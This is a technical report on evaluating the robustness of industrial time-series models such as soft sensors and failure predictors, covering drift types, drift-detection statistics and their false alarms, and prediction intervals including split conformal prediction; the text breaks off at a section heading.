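# Robustness evaluation of industrial time-series models: combining drift monitoring, predictive uncertainty and stress tests

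## What are industrial time-series models, and how do they go wrong in use?

An industrial time-series model is a machine-learning model that uses time-ordered sensor readings from a factory, process plant or power station to calculate a quantity that the operators need to know. Engineers fit the model to past records, check it on other records that they held back, and then connect it to the live sensors. The plant may later change in ways that neither set of records contained, for example when a probe ages, a supplier alters a raw material, or production moves to another product. The model keeps returning numbers at the same pace and in the same format whether or not they are right, and often nobody can check them against the true values until hours later.

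### Three common tasks

Some of the most important quantities in a plant, such as the concentration of a product, are hard to measure continuously because no suitable instrument exists or it costs too much. A soft sensor is a model that estimates such a quantity from others that ordinary instruments measure continuously. Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*, consider soft sensors the most widespread use of machine learning in the process industries, with refineries, steel plants and cement works among the main users. In a penicillin fermentation, for example, instruments report temperature, acidity, dissolved oxygen and the composition of the waste gas every few minutes, and a soft sensor uses those readings to estimate the penicillin concentration.

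Forecasting models predict a future value of a process variable. In one test case from *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026), the model predicts the power output of a single wind turbine over the next six hours from the last 96 hours of readings on 65 channels.

The third task is predicting whether a machine will break down soon, usually as a yes-or-no answer. *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) uses synthetic data on computer-controlled machine tools, with a test set of 2,000 machines, of which 66 fail. At the study's assumed cost of 25,000 US dollars per failure, a workshop that repairs machines only after they break would pay 1.65 million dollars.

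The consequences of a wrong prediction depend on what the model is used for. A missed failure stops a machine, while a false alarm leads to an unneeded inspection or the replacement of a part that was still usable. A wind farm that overestimates its output may have to buy the missing power. Errors in a soft sensor's estimates affect every system that uses them. Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation*, point out that new sampling, laboratory analysis and retraining can take hours or days, and that biased estimates meanwhile affect control, alarms and production schedules.

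A plant's output can depend heavily on a single estimate. *Modern day monitoring and control challenges* (Goldrick, Duran-Villalobos and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated penicillin plant whose operators must keep phenylacetic acid, an ingredient they feed to the fungus, between 600 and 1,800 milligrams per litre. Laboratory results were too infrequent for them to do this reliably. Over five simulated years, the yearly average ranged from 2,578 to 2,950 kg of penicillin per batch, and two to eight batches a year missed the 2,000 kg target. When a soft sensor estimated the acid concentration and an automatic controller used that estimate to adjust the feed, the average rose to 3,517 kg and no batch missed the target. But if the soft sensor read too high, the controller would cut the feed and the fungus would get too little acid.

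### What sets plant data apart

Successive readings resemble each other. A vessel's temperature at 10:12 is close to its temperature at 10:00, so if an engineer splits the readings at random into training and test sets, almost every test reading has a near-duplicate in the training set and the measured error is misleadingly low. Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues (2025), in *Industrial AI Robustness Card*, therefore ask for splits by time or by production batch, with a gap between the sets. This similarity also means a large archive can hold little variety. Continuous plants run at a steady state by design, and Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues (2022), in *Data Quality Over Quantity*, repeat an old description of such plants' records as "data-rich but information-poor".

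Control loops cause further problems. As the fungus in a fermenter grows, it gives off more heat, and the controller opens the cooling-water valve. The temperature barely moves, so the extra heat shows up in the coolant flow instead. A model fitted to such records can get cause and effect backwards, because strong cooling coincides with a slightly warm vessel. When engineers change the control strategy, these patterns change even though the biology is the same. A faulty sensor inside a loop can also disturb the plant. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor vulnerabilities, describes stabilisers that overcompensate for false motion readings and shake the device they should steady. In the same way, a temperature probe that reads low makes a controller heat a vessel that needs no heating.

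Most plants have several operating modes. Siang and colleagues show a record of combustion air flow that falls into four separate ranges. A common cleaning rule discards any reading more than three standard deviations from the mean, but the mean and standard deviation both depend on the mode, so the rule may work poorly. Fermentations pose another difficulty because batches pass through several phases and may vary in length.

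Faults are rare. In the machine-tool test set, 3.3% of machines fail, so a model that never predicts a failure is useless but still 96.7% accurate. Some of the studies in *A Survey of Predictive Maintenance Methods* (2025) therefore score models by the share of failures they catch or by the cost of planned and unplanned breakdowns; one weighted each failure a hundred times as heavily as a normal case. Failures also differ from one another, as *Breaking the Homogeneity Assumption* (2026) stresses. A worn tool and an overheated one leave different traces, so there are even fewer examples of each kind of failure.

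Soft sensors exist because the true value is hard to get, which also makes them hard to check. The true value of whatever a model predicts, often a laboratory result, is called the reference measurement (or label, in machine-learning texts). In the simulated plant of Goldrick and colleagues, instruments report every 12 minutes, while the laboratory measures penicillin every 12 hours and takes another 4 hours to deliver the result. There are therefore 60 sensor readings per laboratory value, and the newest value available describes the vessel as it was 4 to 16 hours earlier.

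Reference measurements are also scarce in real bioreactors. *Learning From Limited Data and Feedback for Cell Culture Process Monitoring* (Peng, Khuat and colleagues, 2025) used runs of about two weeks, each with 14 to 28 reference measurements taken by hand and subject to human error. An optical instrument supplied inputs for the soft sensor every 45 minutes. Between reference measurements, the soft sensor's estimates can mislead operators, and there is nothing to correct the model against. In failure prediction, there may never be a reference, because if a technician replaces a part after a warning, nobody learns whether it would have broken.

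### Three meanings of drift

Engineers and statisticians use the word "drift" for at least three different things.

Sensor drift is an instrument fault in which readings move away from the true value over time. In one batch simulated by Goldrick and colleagues, the acidity probe develops a fault at about hour 50, which does not directly affect the fungus or its penicillin.

Input drift is a change in the distribution of the model's inputs, whatever its cause. For example, a refinery that switches to winter gasoline, which has to evaporate more readily, may run its distillation columns at different temperatures for months.

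Concept drift is a change in the relation between the true inputs and the quantity predicted. For example, if a plant brings in a new strain of fungus that makes more penicillin at the same temperature, acidity and oxygen level, the old soft sensor will underestimate the penicillin in batch after batch. *Challenges in the Development of Soft Sensors for Bioprocesses*, by Brunner, Siegl and colleagues, says that engineers must add training data, and sometimes rebuild the model, after events such as a new strain or a seasonal change in the nutrients.

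Probability notation makes the difference exact. Write X for the inputs and Y for the quantity to predict. Their joint distribution splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

P(X) describes how often each combination of inputs occurs, and P(Y | X) describes how likely each value of Y is for given inputs. The winter gasoline changes P(X), while the new strain changes P(Y | X). Both factors can change together, and according to *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) they often do.

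Terms and definitions vary in the literature. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) uses "virtual drift" and "data drift" for a change in P(X), and "real drift" as another name for concept drift. *Learning under Concept Drift* uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) includes worn sensors among the causes of concept drift, which the definition used here rules out.

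A sensor fault does not change either factor, as long as X stands for the true state of the plant and the sensor is not part of a control loop. It changes only the recorded value, X′. For example, if Y = 2X and a probe begins to read one unit too high, then X′ = X + 1. A model that applies the old rule to the recorded value returns 2X′ = 2X + 2, which is always 2 too high. In the records, the relation has become Y = 2X′ − 2. An analyst who had only those records would find new input values and a new relation to Y, just as if the process had changed, even though it had not.

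Klymenko (2026) proved in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* that readings from a single sensor are not, in general, enough to tell a process change from an instrument fault. Each reading is the sum of the true value, the instrument's bias and random noise. Adding a step to the true value gives the same sum as adding an equal step to the bias. The readings therefore have the same distribution in both cases, and no test that uses only those readings can do better than chance.

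Outside knowledge can help distinguish a sensor fault from a real process change. If the pumps cannot fill a tank faster than a known rate, a faster rise in the level reading must come from the instrument. A second sensor also helps if it measures the rate of change and does not share the fault. In Klymenko's simulated streams, the software correctly attributed 2 of 207 detected sensor drifts to the instrument with one channel, and 198 of 213 with two. Misattribution sends a technician to a working sensor or leads operators to react to a process change that never happened.

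### Five types of failure

From here on, "sensor faults" include errors that arise between the instrument and the software, such as gaps and wrong timestamps. Klymenko treats these errors as a separate cause.

| Type | What changes | Example in a fermentation |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty input sensor | The recorded inputs X′; the process stays the same | The acidity probe reads higher every day |
| New operating condition | P(X) moves to values with few or no training examples | The air supply fails and dissolved oxygen drops far below its usual range |
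| Changed process relation | P(Y \| X) | A new strain makes more penicillin under the same conditions |
| Faulty reference measurement | The recorded Y; process and inputs stay the same | The laboratory dilutes a sample wrongly |
| Harmless input change | P(X), within a range where the model stays accurate | Warmer cooling water in summer raises the coolant flow |

A harmless input change is not a model failure, but it is on the list because it may still set off input alarms. Operators who get many such alarms stop checking them. A faulty reference measurement makes a sound model look bad, and engineers who retrain on it build the error into the next version.

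The categories in the table are harder to separate in practice. Zong and colleagues, who work on ore processing and fermentation, sort mismatches by offset, distorted scale, hidden load, speed of response and a shifted link to the output. Offset and distorted scale are plainly sensor faults. Hidden load, such as a change in the ore arriving from upstream, is harder to place. If a sensor measures the ore's properties and the model uses the reading, poorer ore is a new operating condition. Without such a sensor, the same inputs go with different outputs, so the records show a changed relation.

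### The IndPenSim dataset

Several studies in later sections use the same public data from IndPenSim, a simulation of a 100,000-litre penicillin fermentation that Goldrick and colleagues developed from the batch records of a real one. Goldrick (2019) published a set of 100 simulated batches. Batches 1 to 30 follow a fixed recipe, operators adjust the feeds in batches 31 to 60, an automatic controller runs batches 61 to 90, and batches 91 to 100 contain faults that cause process deviations. According to STAMM's *IndPenSim benchmark dataset*, a guide from a project on soft-sensor monitoring, the data include 39 process variables and another 2,199 values per sample from a simulated Raman spectrometer, an optical instrument that responds to the chemical composition of the broth.

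The grouping suits tests under changed conditions. *Towards Intrinsically Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification in Industrial Data-Driven Models via Diffusion Sampler* (2026) trains a soft sensor on batches 1 to 60 and tests it on batches 61 to 90, which use a new control strategy. Metcalfe, Acosta-Pavas and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a machine learning operations (MLOps) soft sensor for real-time predictions*, use batches 91 to 100 to study what they call concept drift. The simulator can produce sensor errors and failures of aeration, stirring and feed. It is doubtful that these are all concept drift in the narrow sense, because a failed air supply, for example, is primarily a new operating condition and leaves the equations that link oxygen to growth unchanged.

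Caution is needed with any result on this dataset because the data are simulated and the dataset's makers chose the faults. The dataset also contains a continuous penicillin value alongside the sparse laboratory values, so a study that scores its model on the continuous value has far more reference data than a plant would.

### What robustness means

Many soft sensors rely on the assumption that data in use will follow the same distribution as the training data. *Comprehensive Analysis on Machine Learning Approaches for Interpretable and Stable Soft Sensors* (Cao, Wang and colleagues) says this assumption often fails in industry. A model needs robustness when it does. *Quantifying Robustness* (Windmann, Boschmann and colleagues, 2025) quotes a general definition that requires a model to maintain its performance "under any circumstances", which nobody can test. The paper's own definition for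 industrial data names the disturbances, such as sensor drift, noise and irregular sampling, and measures how performance falls as each grows stronger.

In this report, robustness means keeping performance under specified disturbances, so a model may be robust to noise but not to gaps in the data. A robust model can still perform poorly. For example, a formula that always returns the same number performs no worse when its inputs fail.

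Drift monitoring compares incoming data with earlier data and can give a warning before any laboratory result comes in. For each estimate, a prediction interval gives the operator a range that should contain the true value with a stated frequency. Before the model is installed, engineers run stress tests in which they add faults of known size to recorded data and measure how much accuracy the model loses.

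## What can drift monitoring detect, and when does it raise false alarms?

The simplest drift monitors use only sensor readings, which reach a plant's computers within minutes. An engineer picks a reference window of past readings from a time when the model worked well. The monitoring software calculates a distance between those readings and the readings in a current window, such as the last 24 hours, and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.

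The choice of reference window and current window affects when drift monitoring raises an alarm. If the reference window covers only one product, the first day of another product will set off an alarm even when the model performs well on both. A short current window reveals changes quickly but contains few readings, while a long one can hide a recent change by mixing new readings with older ones.

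### Measuring the distance

For a single sensor, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, D. Write F_ref(x) for the share of reference readings at or below a value x, and F_cur(x) for the same share in the current window. D is the largest gap between the two:

D = max |F_ref(x) − F_cur(x)|

Suppose the reference window holds temperatures of 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74 °C, and the current window holds 72, 73, 74, 75 and 76 °C.

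| x (°C) | F_ref(x) | F_cur(x) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 71 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 72 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 73 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 74 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 75 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 76 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The largest gap is 0.4, so D = 0.4.

The Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance, measures how far the readings have moved. For two windows of equal size, it is the average absolute difference between readings of the same rank, with the lowest paired with the lowest and so on. Here every pair differs by 2 °C, so the distance is 2 °C. If the highest current reading were 96 °C instead of 76 °C, the distance would rise to 6 °C, while D would stay at 0.4. The Wasserstein distance therefore reflects the size of a shift better than D does, but a single extreme reading can dominate it.

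D has the advantage of a ready-made threshold. If the readings are independent and nothing has changed, D exceeds the following value in about 5% of comparisons, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of readings in the two windows:

D₀.₀₅ ≈ 1.36 × √((n₁ + n₂) / (n₁n₂))

The threshold is 0.86 with five readings in each window, so the example gives no alarm, but it falls to 0.061 with 1,000 readings in each. In bell-shaped data, a shift of only 0.15 standard deviations is enough to reach this lower threshold, and many models would tolerate it.

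Some widely used distances have a fixed threshold that ignores the number of readings. The population stability index, which banks use to monitor credit scores, sorts the readings into bins (usually ten) and compares the share in each bin. By convention, a value above 0.2 means drift. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) drew random daily batches from an unchanging census dataset for 30 simulated days. The index raised false alarms on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on 12 days with 150, and on fewer than two with 200. With 50 records, each bin holds only about five, so chance alone changes the shares a lot.

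### Changes in how sensors relate

The easiest way to monitor a plant with many sensors is to run one test on each, but these tests miss any change that affects only the relation between sensors. Suppose coolant flow normally rises with the heat a vessel gives off, so that four pairs of readings, in scaled units, are (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). Later the pairs are (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1). Flow now falls as heat rises, which is a serious fault, but each sensor still shows the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 once, so D is zero for both.

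*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on simulated data with 100 variables, where only the correlations changed, from zero to between 0.05 and 0.08. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on each variable, corrected for the number of tests, missed 91 to 99% of these changes.

Their own method compares all variables at once. It splits the training data, the reference window and the current window into batches, then measures how far each reference batch and each current batch lies from a training batch. A t-test checks whether the two sets of distances differ on average. The abstract describes this as statistical process control, but the method contains no control chart. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the distance, the method missed 5% of the weakest correlation changes and none of the stronger ones. With the same distance, it missed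 more than 90% of small shifts in the mean, which the single-variable tests caught every time. A plant would therefore benefit from running both kinds of test.

All of these data were independent random draws, unlike plant readings. The paper also reports a mean of 1 instead of 0 for the data with changed correlations, presumably a misprint, because the single-variable tests would have detected such a large shift immediately.

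Another way to check many sensors together for drift is to train a classifier to tell old readings from new ones. If the classifier succeeds, the distributions differ. Engineers have to leave out variables such as a running-hours counter, which would let the classifier separate any two windows. No method that uses only inputs can detect concept drift that leaves the input distribution unchanged.

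### Checking one reading at a time

A drift test compares two collections of readings, while an operating-domain check determines whether a single reading, or one set of simultaneous readings, falls within the conditions the model is meant to handle.

The simplest check sets a fixed range for each sensor. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, built such a check for a drone whose camera software looks for people on a landing site. They used the training data and their own judgement to set the limits, allowing altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and camera tilts of up to 10 degrees either way. A plant engineer could set similar ranges for temperature, pressure and flow.

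Checking each input against a fixed range can miss combinations of values that never occurred in training. Torens and colleagues therefore used the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations, to check several image properties together. If two sensors with a correlation of 0.9 both read 1.5 standard deviations above their means, their Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the data is about 1.5. If one reads 1.5 above and the other 1.5 below, the distance is about 6.7, although each reading is unremarkable by itself.

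The Mahalanobis distance works best when the training data form a single cloud, and a plant with several operating modes has several. A kernel density estimate can handle this. It places a small bump of width h on each of the n training readings xᵢ and averages them:

f(x) = (1/nh) Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h)

K is the shape of the bump, often a bell curve. Suppose an air flow in the training data was always near 200 or near 400 units. A new reading of 300 falls within a fixed range of 180 to 420 and is close to the overall mean, but the estimated density there is almost zero. The engineer chooses a cut-off density and treats any reading with a lower density as outside the operating domain. The method needs far more training data as the number of sensors grows, so it works best for small groups of sensors.

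If the cut-off excludes the rarest 1% of normal readings, a sensor that reports every minute will produce about 14 false alarms a day. A stricter cut-off should improve the accuracy of the remaining predictions, as Torens and colleagues note, but it also leaves operators without a prediction more often.

Domain checks and drift tests can disagree. If a plant runs at its highest permitted flow all week, a drift test will probably raise an alarm even though every reading is inside the domain. Conversely, one reading from a state the model never saw will fail the domain check but hardly affect a drift test on a window of 1,000 readings.

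### Monitors that use reference measurements

When reference measurements are available, engineers can monitor the model's errors directly. Factories have long used control charts for product quality, and the same charts work for prediction errors. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the amounts by which errors exceed their usual level:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − μ₀ − k)

Here eₜ is the size of the latest error, μ₀ is the usual error and k is an allowance for small fluctuations. The chart signals a change when S exceeds a limit h. The Page–Hinkley test is similar but replaces the fixed μ₀ with the running average of the errors.

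Suppose a penicillin soft sensor is usually wrong by 1 gram per litre, with k = 0.25 and h = 2, and a new strain raises the usual error to 1.75 grams per litre. Each laboratory result now adds 0.5 to S, which passes 2 at the fifth result. In the simulated plant of Goldrick and colleagues, where samples are taken every 12 hours and results take 4 hours, the alarm would come 52 to 64 hours after the change.

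The Drift Detection Method (DDM) monitors predictions that are either right or wrong, such as failure warnings. After t predictions, it calculates the share that were wrong, pₜ, and its standard deviation, sₜ = √(pₜ(1 − pₜ)/t). It stores the values from the point where pₜ + sₜ was lowest as p_min and s_min. It gives a warning when pₜ + sₜ reaches p_min + 2s_min, and declares drift at p_min + 3s_min. If 10 of the first 100 predictions are wrong and pₜ + sₜ is at its lowest so far, s_min is 0.03 and DDM declares drift when pₜ + sₜ reaches 0.19. To use DDM with a soft sensor, an engineer has to decide how large an error counts as wrong.

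ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent errors and splits it in two at many different points. As *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains* (2019) describes, it discards the older part when the average errors of the two parts differ by more than a threshold. For errors scaled between 0 and 1, the basic threshold is

ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / 2m), with m = n₀n₁/(n₀ + n₁)

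where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their sum and δ controls the false-alarm rate. With 400 errors split evenly and δ = 0.002, ε is 0.26, so the error rate would have to rise by 26 percentage points. Software versions often use a tighter bound. Still, at two laboratory results a day, 400 errors take 200 days to collect. ADWIN suits data streams in which the true answer follows almost every prediction, and few soft sensors have that.

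### How well do the error-based detectors work?

*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, June 2026) is the widest recent comparison, testing 15 methods on eight data streams. Six streams were synthetic, each with 40,000 examples and three known changes, and the other two contained electricity prices and network traffic. Eleven of the methods were detectors that trigger retraining of a single classifier. The other four were ensembles, which keep several classifiers and reweight or replace them as data arrive.

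The researchers scored each method by the accuracy of the resulting classifications, measured by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With decision trees as classifiers, the 11 detectors averaged 0.58 to 0.69 on sudden changes and 0.58 to 0.60 on gradual ones. The best ensemble, an adaptive random forest, reached 0.94 on both. On the two real streams, the detectors averaged 0.71 to 0.77 and the best ensemble 0.88.

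These results are of limited help in choosing a drift monitor. AUC measures the classifier's performance, so a detector that fires at random may score well if frequent retraining helps. Khan and Sadaoui knew where the synthetic changes were but did not report how many false alarms or missed changes occurred, or how long detection took. On several synthetic streams, the classifier's AUC stayed close to 0.5 with most detectors, so retraining achieved almost nothing. The results for the real streams also look unreliable because the figures for five control-chart detectors are identical to those for five window-based detectors, possibly through a copying error. All eight streams were classification tasks, and none involved a soft sensor.

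*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) counted false alarms on synthetic streams of 20,000 examples. At their default settings, Page–Hinkley had a false-alarm rate of 13%, ADWIN 18% and DDM 65%. ADWIN also missed 60% of the changes on one type of stream. When Oda tuned Page–Hinkley until it raised no false alarms, it missed every change on that type of stream. Oda's own detector made no mistakes in 40 runs, but Oda also designed the test, and with only 40 runs the true error rate could still be as high as about 9%.

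One of Oda's findings matters especially for plants. Delaying the true answers by 1,000 examples delayed the detection of a changed relation by exactly 1,000 examples. The delay did not affect the detection of input drift, which needs no answers.

### False alarms from dependent readings

The standard threshold for D assumes independent readings, but successive plant readings resemble each other. Lag-one correlation measures this similarity between each reading and the next. If r is the lag-one correlation, n readings carry about as much information about the mean as

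n_eff = n × (1 − r)/(1 + r)

independent ones. The formula applies to a simple process in which each reading depends directly only on the one before. With 1,000 readings and r = 0.95, the effective sample size is 1,000 × 0.05/1.95, or about 26.

The 5% threshold for D is 0.061 for two windows of 1,000 independent readings and 0.38 for two windows of 26. A monitor using the lower threshold would repeatedly raise alarms in a plant where nothing had changed. The higher figure is only a rough guide, because the formula concerns the mean and D compares whole distributions.

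In *Testing for differences between two distributions in the presence of serial correlation* (2021), a study for climate researchers, Lanzante simulated how often the ordinary test gives false positives on correlated data. As the correlation rose, the false positive rate climbed to between 30 and 50%. Using the effective sample size reduced the errors but made the test too cautious, so it missed some differences that a properly adjusted test would have found. Lanzante recommends finding the threshold by simulation. The analyst generates many pairs of windows from one unchanging process with the same correlation as the real data, calculates the statistic for each pair, and sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of the pairs exceed. This works only if the simulated process resembles the real one, and a plant with regular cycles would need a different model.

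Another remedy is the block bootstrap, which *Nonparametric Block Bootstrap Kolmogorov-Smirnov Goodness-of-Fit Test* (2025) applies to the related problem of comparing one series with a theoretical distribution. The bootstrap builds artificial series by drawing blocks of consecutive readings from the record, which preserves most of the dependence within each block. Engineers can also use fewer readings. At a lag-one correlation of 0.95, readings 60 steps apart have a correlation of about 0.05, so keeping every sixtieth makes them nearly independent. That leaves 17 of the original 1,000, so the windows have to cover a longer time.

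Engineers can also set thresholds from the plant's own history, but the readings need to stay in their original order. In the experiments in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), thresholds set on shuffled data gave false-alarm rates between 68 and 99% on two real streams. Thresholds set on data in time order removed these alarms, but the detectors then caught almost none of the faults that the researchers had added. Dependence between readings explained only part of the problem. The streams also contained real changes, which made it hard to define a normal period.

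Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data*, argue that the usual definition of "no change" does not suit dependent data. A process can keep the same distribution for years and still stay above its average for a whole month. An alarm in that month would be statistically false, even though the model is receiving data that differ from its training data.

### Many sensors, many hours

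Even a perfectly calibrated test gives false alarms if the software repeats it often enough. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in w independent tests is 1 − 0.95^w, or 71% in a day for one sensor tested hourly. A plant with 50 sensors runs 1,200 tests a day at that rate and can expect 60 false alarms. Overlapping windows worsen the problem, according to *Detection of data drift and outliers affecting machine learning model performance* (2020). Klymenko's two-channel software, built to tell different causes of change apart, still raised 73 false alarms in 338 hours of simulated data, or about five a day.

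The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. For 1,200 tests, the 5% rate becomes about 0.004% per test, and the threshold for D rises from 0.061 to about 0.10, assuming 1,000 independent readings in each window. With an effective sample size of 26, the threshold rises from 0.38 to about 0.64, which only very large changes would reach. Singh reports that the correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the paper's tables show the same counts with and without it.

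A monitor can also require several alarms in a row. *Physics-Informed Drift Diagnosis for Laser-Plasma Accelerator Operations* (2026) uses separate windows of 40 readings and gives the false-alarm rate in each direction as (α/2)^k, where α is the rate for one window and k is the number of consecutive alarms required. With α = 0.05 and k = 3, that is about 1 in 64,000. The calculation assumes that successive windows are independent, but in slow plant processes they often are not. Waiting for repeated alarms also delays the detection of real drift.

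Some newer methods allow continuous checking. In a betting test, the software starts with an imaginary stake and bets repeatedly that the data have changed. If they have not, the chance that the stake ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%, however often the software checks. In Oda's benchmark, such a test raised no false alarms and took about 20% longer to detect real changes. This guarantee holds only if the bets are fair, and strongly correlated readings can make them unfair because past values help predict the next one. Control charts based on conformal prediction have a similar aim.

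Poorly chosen thresholds may matter more than any of this in practice. *Unsupervised and explainable authorization of change point in multivariate industrial data* (2026) cites a review of more than 60 patents and papers on rotating machinery, which attributed most false alarms to fixed, manually set thresholds. Such thresholds could not separate faults from normal operating variation. A separate reference window for each operating mode would remove some of these alarms.

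### Is drift detection ill-posed?

In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) object to drift detection in general. They argue that a detector's result describes only the readings in the windows somebody chose, not the process itself, and that in practice nobody can check whether the process really changed.

In one example, the mean of a quantity rises in small steps from 0 to 10 over 100 time units, with a standard deviation of 1. A detector has to split the record to compare the start with the end. An early split represents the start well but the end badly, a late split does the reverse, and a split in the middle represents neither well.

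The example is weaker than it looks. Wherever the split falls, the means of the two parts differ by about 5 instead of the true 10. The choice of window therefore distorts the estimated size of the drift, but almost any reasonable test with enough readings would still raise an alarm. The paper acknowledges that a detector might well notice the change.

Whether a monitor reports drift can depend on the time windows it compares. Cooling water from a river, for example, is warmer in the afternoon than at night. A monitor that compares the last six hours with the six before will correctly report drift several times a day, while one that compares whole days will, also correctly, report none.

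Drift is best defined over a given period, so that one can say whether it occurred. In *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains*, readings drift over a period if they depend statistically on the time at which they were taken. The paper's detector tests for this dependence using the time of every reading in a single window, so nobody has to choose where to split the window. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* develops this view, which treats a detector as a statistical test with a known false-alarm rate. That rate may no longer hold when readings depend on one another. Engineers also still have to choose the period, but they can choose one that fits their purpose, such as whole days for river water or whole batches for a fermentation, and state it with the result.

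Drift alarms are easier to verify in a plant than in the public datasets that researchers usually study, because a technician can compare a suspect probe with a calibrated one and the laboratory can analyse an extra sample. These checks cost money and will not settle every case.

Gower-Winter and colleagues also compared classifiers that reset themselves after a drift alarm with classifiers that retrained at regular intervals, using 11 classification streams. Regularly retrained random forests were among the best methods. The better of two such forests beat the adaptive random forest on all 11 streams when the adaptive forest learned on the same delayed schedule. The researchers conclude that the choice of classifier often matters more than drift detection.

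This comparison mixes the effect of the detector with that of the classifier. When the classifier was the same, detectors often helped. Simple decision trees had a median rank of 13 without adaptation, 13 with regular resets, and 9 to 12 with a detector, depending on which one was used (lower is better). The authors say that the purpose of drift detection is "misplaced", and that methods should instead show where and how the data changed.

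The experiments also supply the correct answer for every example, either immediately or after a short wait. For most streams, the random forests retrained after every 50 answers. A plant with two laboratory results a day would need 25 days to collect 50, while an input monitor could alert its engineers to a failing sensor within hours.

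## How are prediction intervals made and checked, and when do they stop being reliable?

A drift alarm shows that the data have changed, but an operator also needs to know how far off a particular estimate could be. For example, a soft sensor might estimate 20 grams of penicillin per litre and give a 90% prediction interval of 18 to 22. If the method works, about nine in ten such intervals contain the true value.

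### Noise and lack of data

Part of a model's error comes from random variation in the process and the instruments. Two samples taken from a vessel a minute apart will give slightly different laboratory results, and more training data will not change that. Diniz, Pinto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Operational Safety with Conformal Prediction in Soft Sensors*, call the uncertainty from this variation aleatory and contrast it with epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge. A soft sensor trained on only three batches with low oxygen has a lot of epistemic uncertainty whenever oxygen is low, and more such batches would reduce it.

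The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on what the plant measures. An unmeasured impurity looks like random noise in the yield until the plant installs an instrument for it. An interval has to allow for both kinds, because one that reflects only noise will be too narrow in conditions that are rare in the model's training data.

### Intervals from the model itself

In quantile regression, the model learns two curves, such as the 5th and 95th percentiles of the true value for given inputs. For the 95th percentile, training penalises an underestimate 19 times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size, so about 5% of the training values end up above the curve. The width of the interval between the curves mainly reflects noise. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (Gao, Perathoner and colleagues, 2026) points out that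 such intervals generally have no coverage guarantee.

An ensemble is a group of models that engineers train on different samples of the data or from different random starting points. The models' predictions tend to differ where data are scarce, and their spread indicates epistemic uncertainty. This spread leaves out process noise unless the engineer adds an estimate of it. All the models may also make similar errors, especially if they were trained on the same archive.

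Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread from a single neural network. The software makes many predictions, each with a different random selection of the network's units switched off. The middle 90% of these predictions form the interval. *Using Monte Carlo conformal prediction to evaluate the uncertainty of deep learning* estimated the clay content of soil from infrared measurements and found that these 90% intervals contained the true value in only 74% of cases.

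### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from errors the model has actually made. In the split version, the engineer keeps some data out of training as a calibration set, runs the trained model on it, and records the size of each error. With n errors and a permitted miss rate α, the half-width of the interval is the k-th smallest error, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

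and the brackets mean rounding up. For 99 errors and a 90% target, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 2 grams per litre, every interval runs from 2 below the estimate to 2 above it.

The rule rests on a simple argument about ranks. Suppose the next error comes from the same source as the 99 earlier ones, so that any order of the 100 errors is equally likely. The new error then has the same chance of taking each of the 100 places in a ranking by size. It has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and in that case the interval contains the true value. In general, and provided no two errors are equal, the guarantee is

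1 − α ≤ P(true value inside the interval) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The guarantee holds for any model and any distribution of errors. A poor model simply gets wide intervals.

A 90% interval needs at least 9 calibration errors, and a 95% interval needs at least 19. With eight errors and a 90% target, k is 9, but there is no ninth error, so the interval would have to be infinitely wide. The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have drawn. With 99 errors, coverage varies from set to set around 90%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

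The basic method uses the same width everywhere, including in conditions where the model is much less certain. One remedy is to divide each calibration error by the model's own estimate of its uncertainty, σ̂(x), before ranking the errors. If the resulting threshold is 1.6, the half-width is 1.6 where σ̂ is 1 and 3.2 where σ̂ is 2. Conformal prediction can also correct intervals from another method. In the soil study, plain conformal intervals met the 90% target with a mean width of 11.11 percentage points of clay. After conformal correction, the dropout intervals had 91% coverage and a mean width of 9.05 points. The study also reports that the corrected intervals handle soils unlike the training data, but a referee disagreed because the intervals were not significantly wider for those soils and the results table gave no coverage for them.

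### Why plant data break the guarantee

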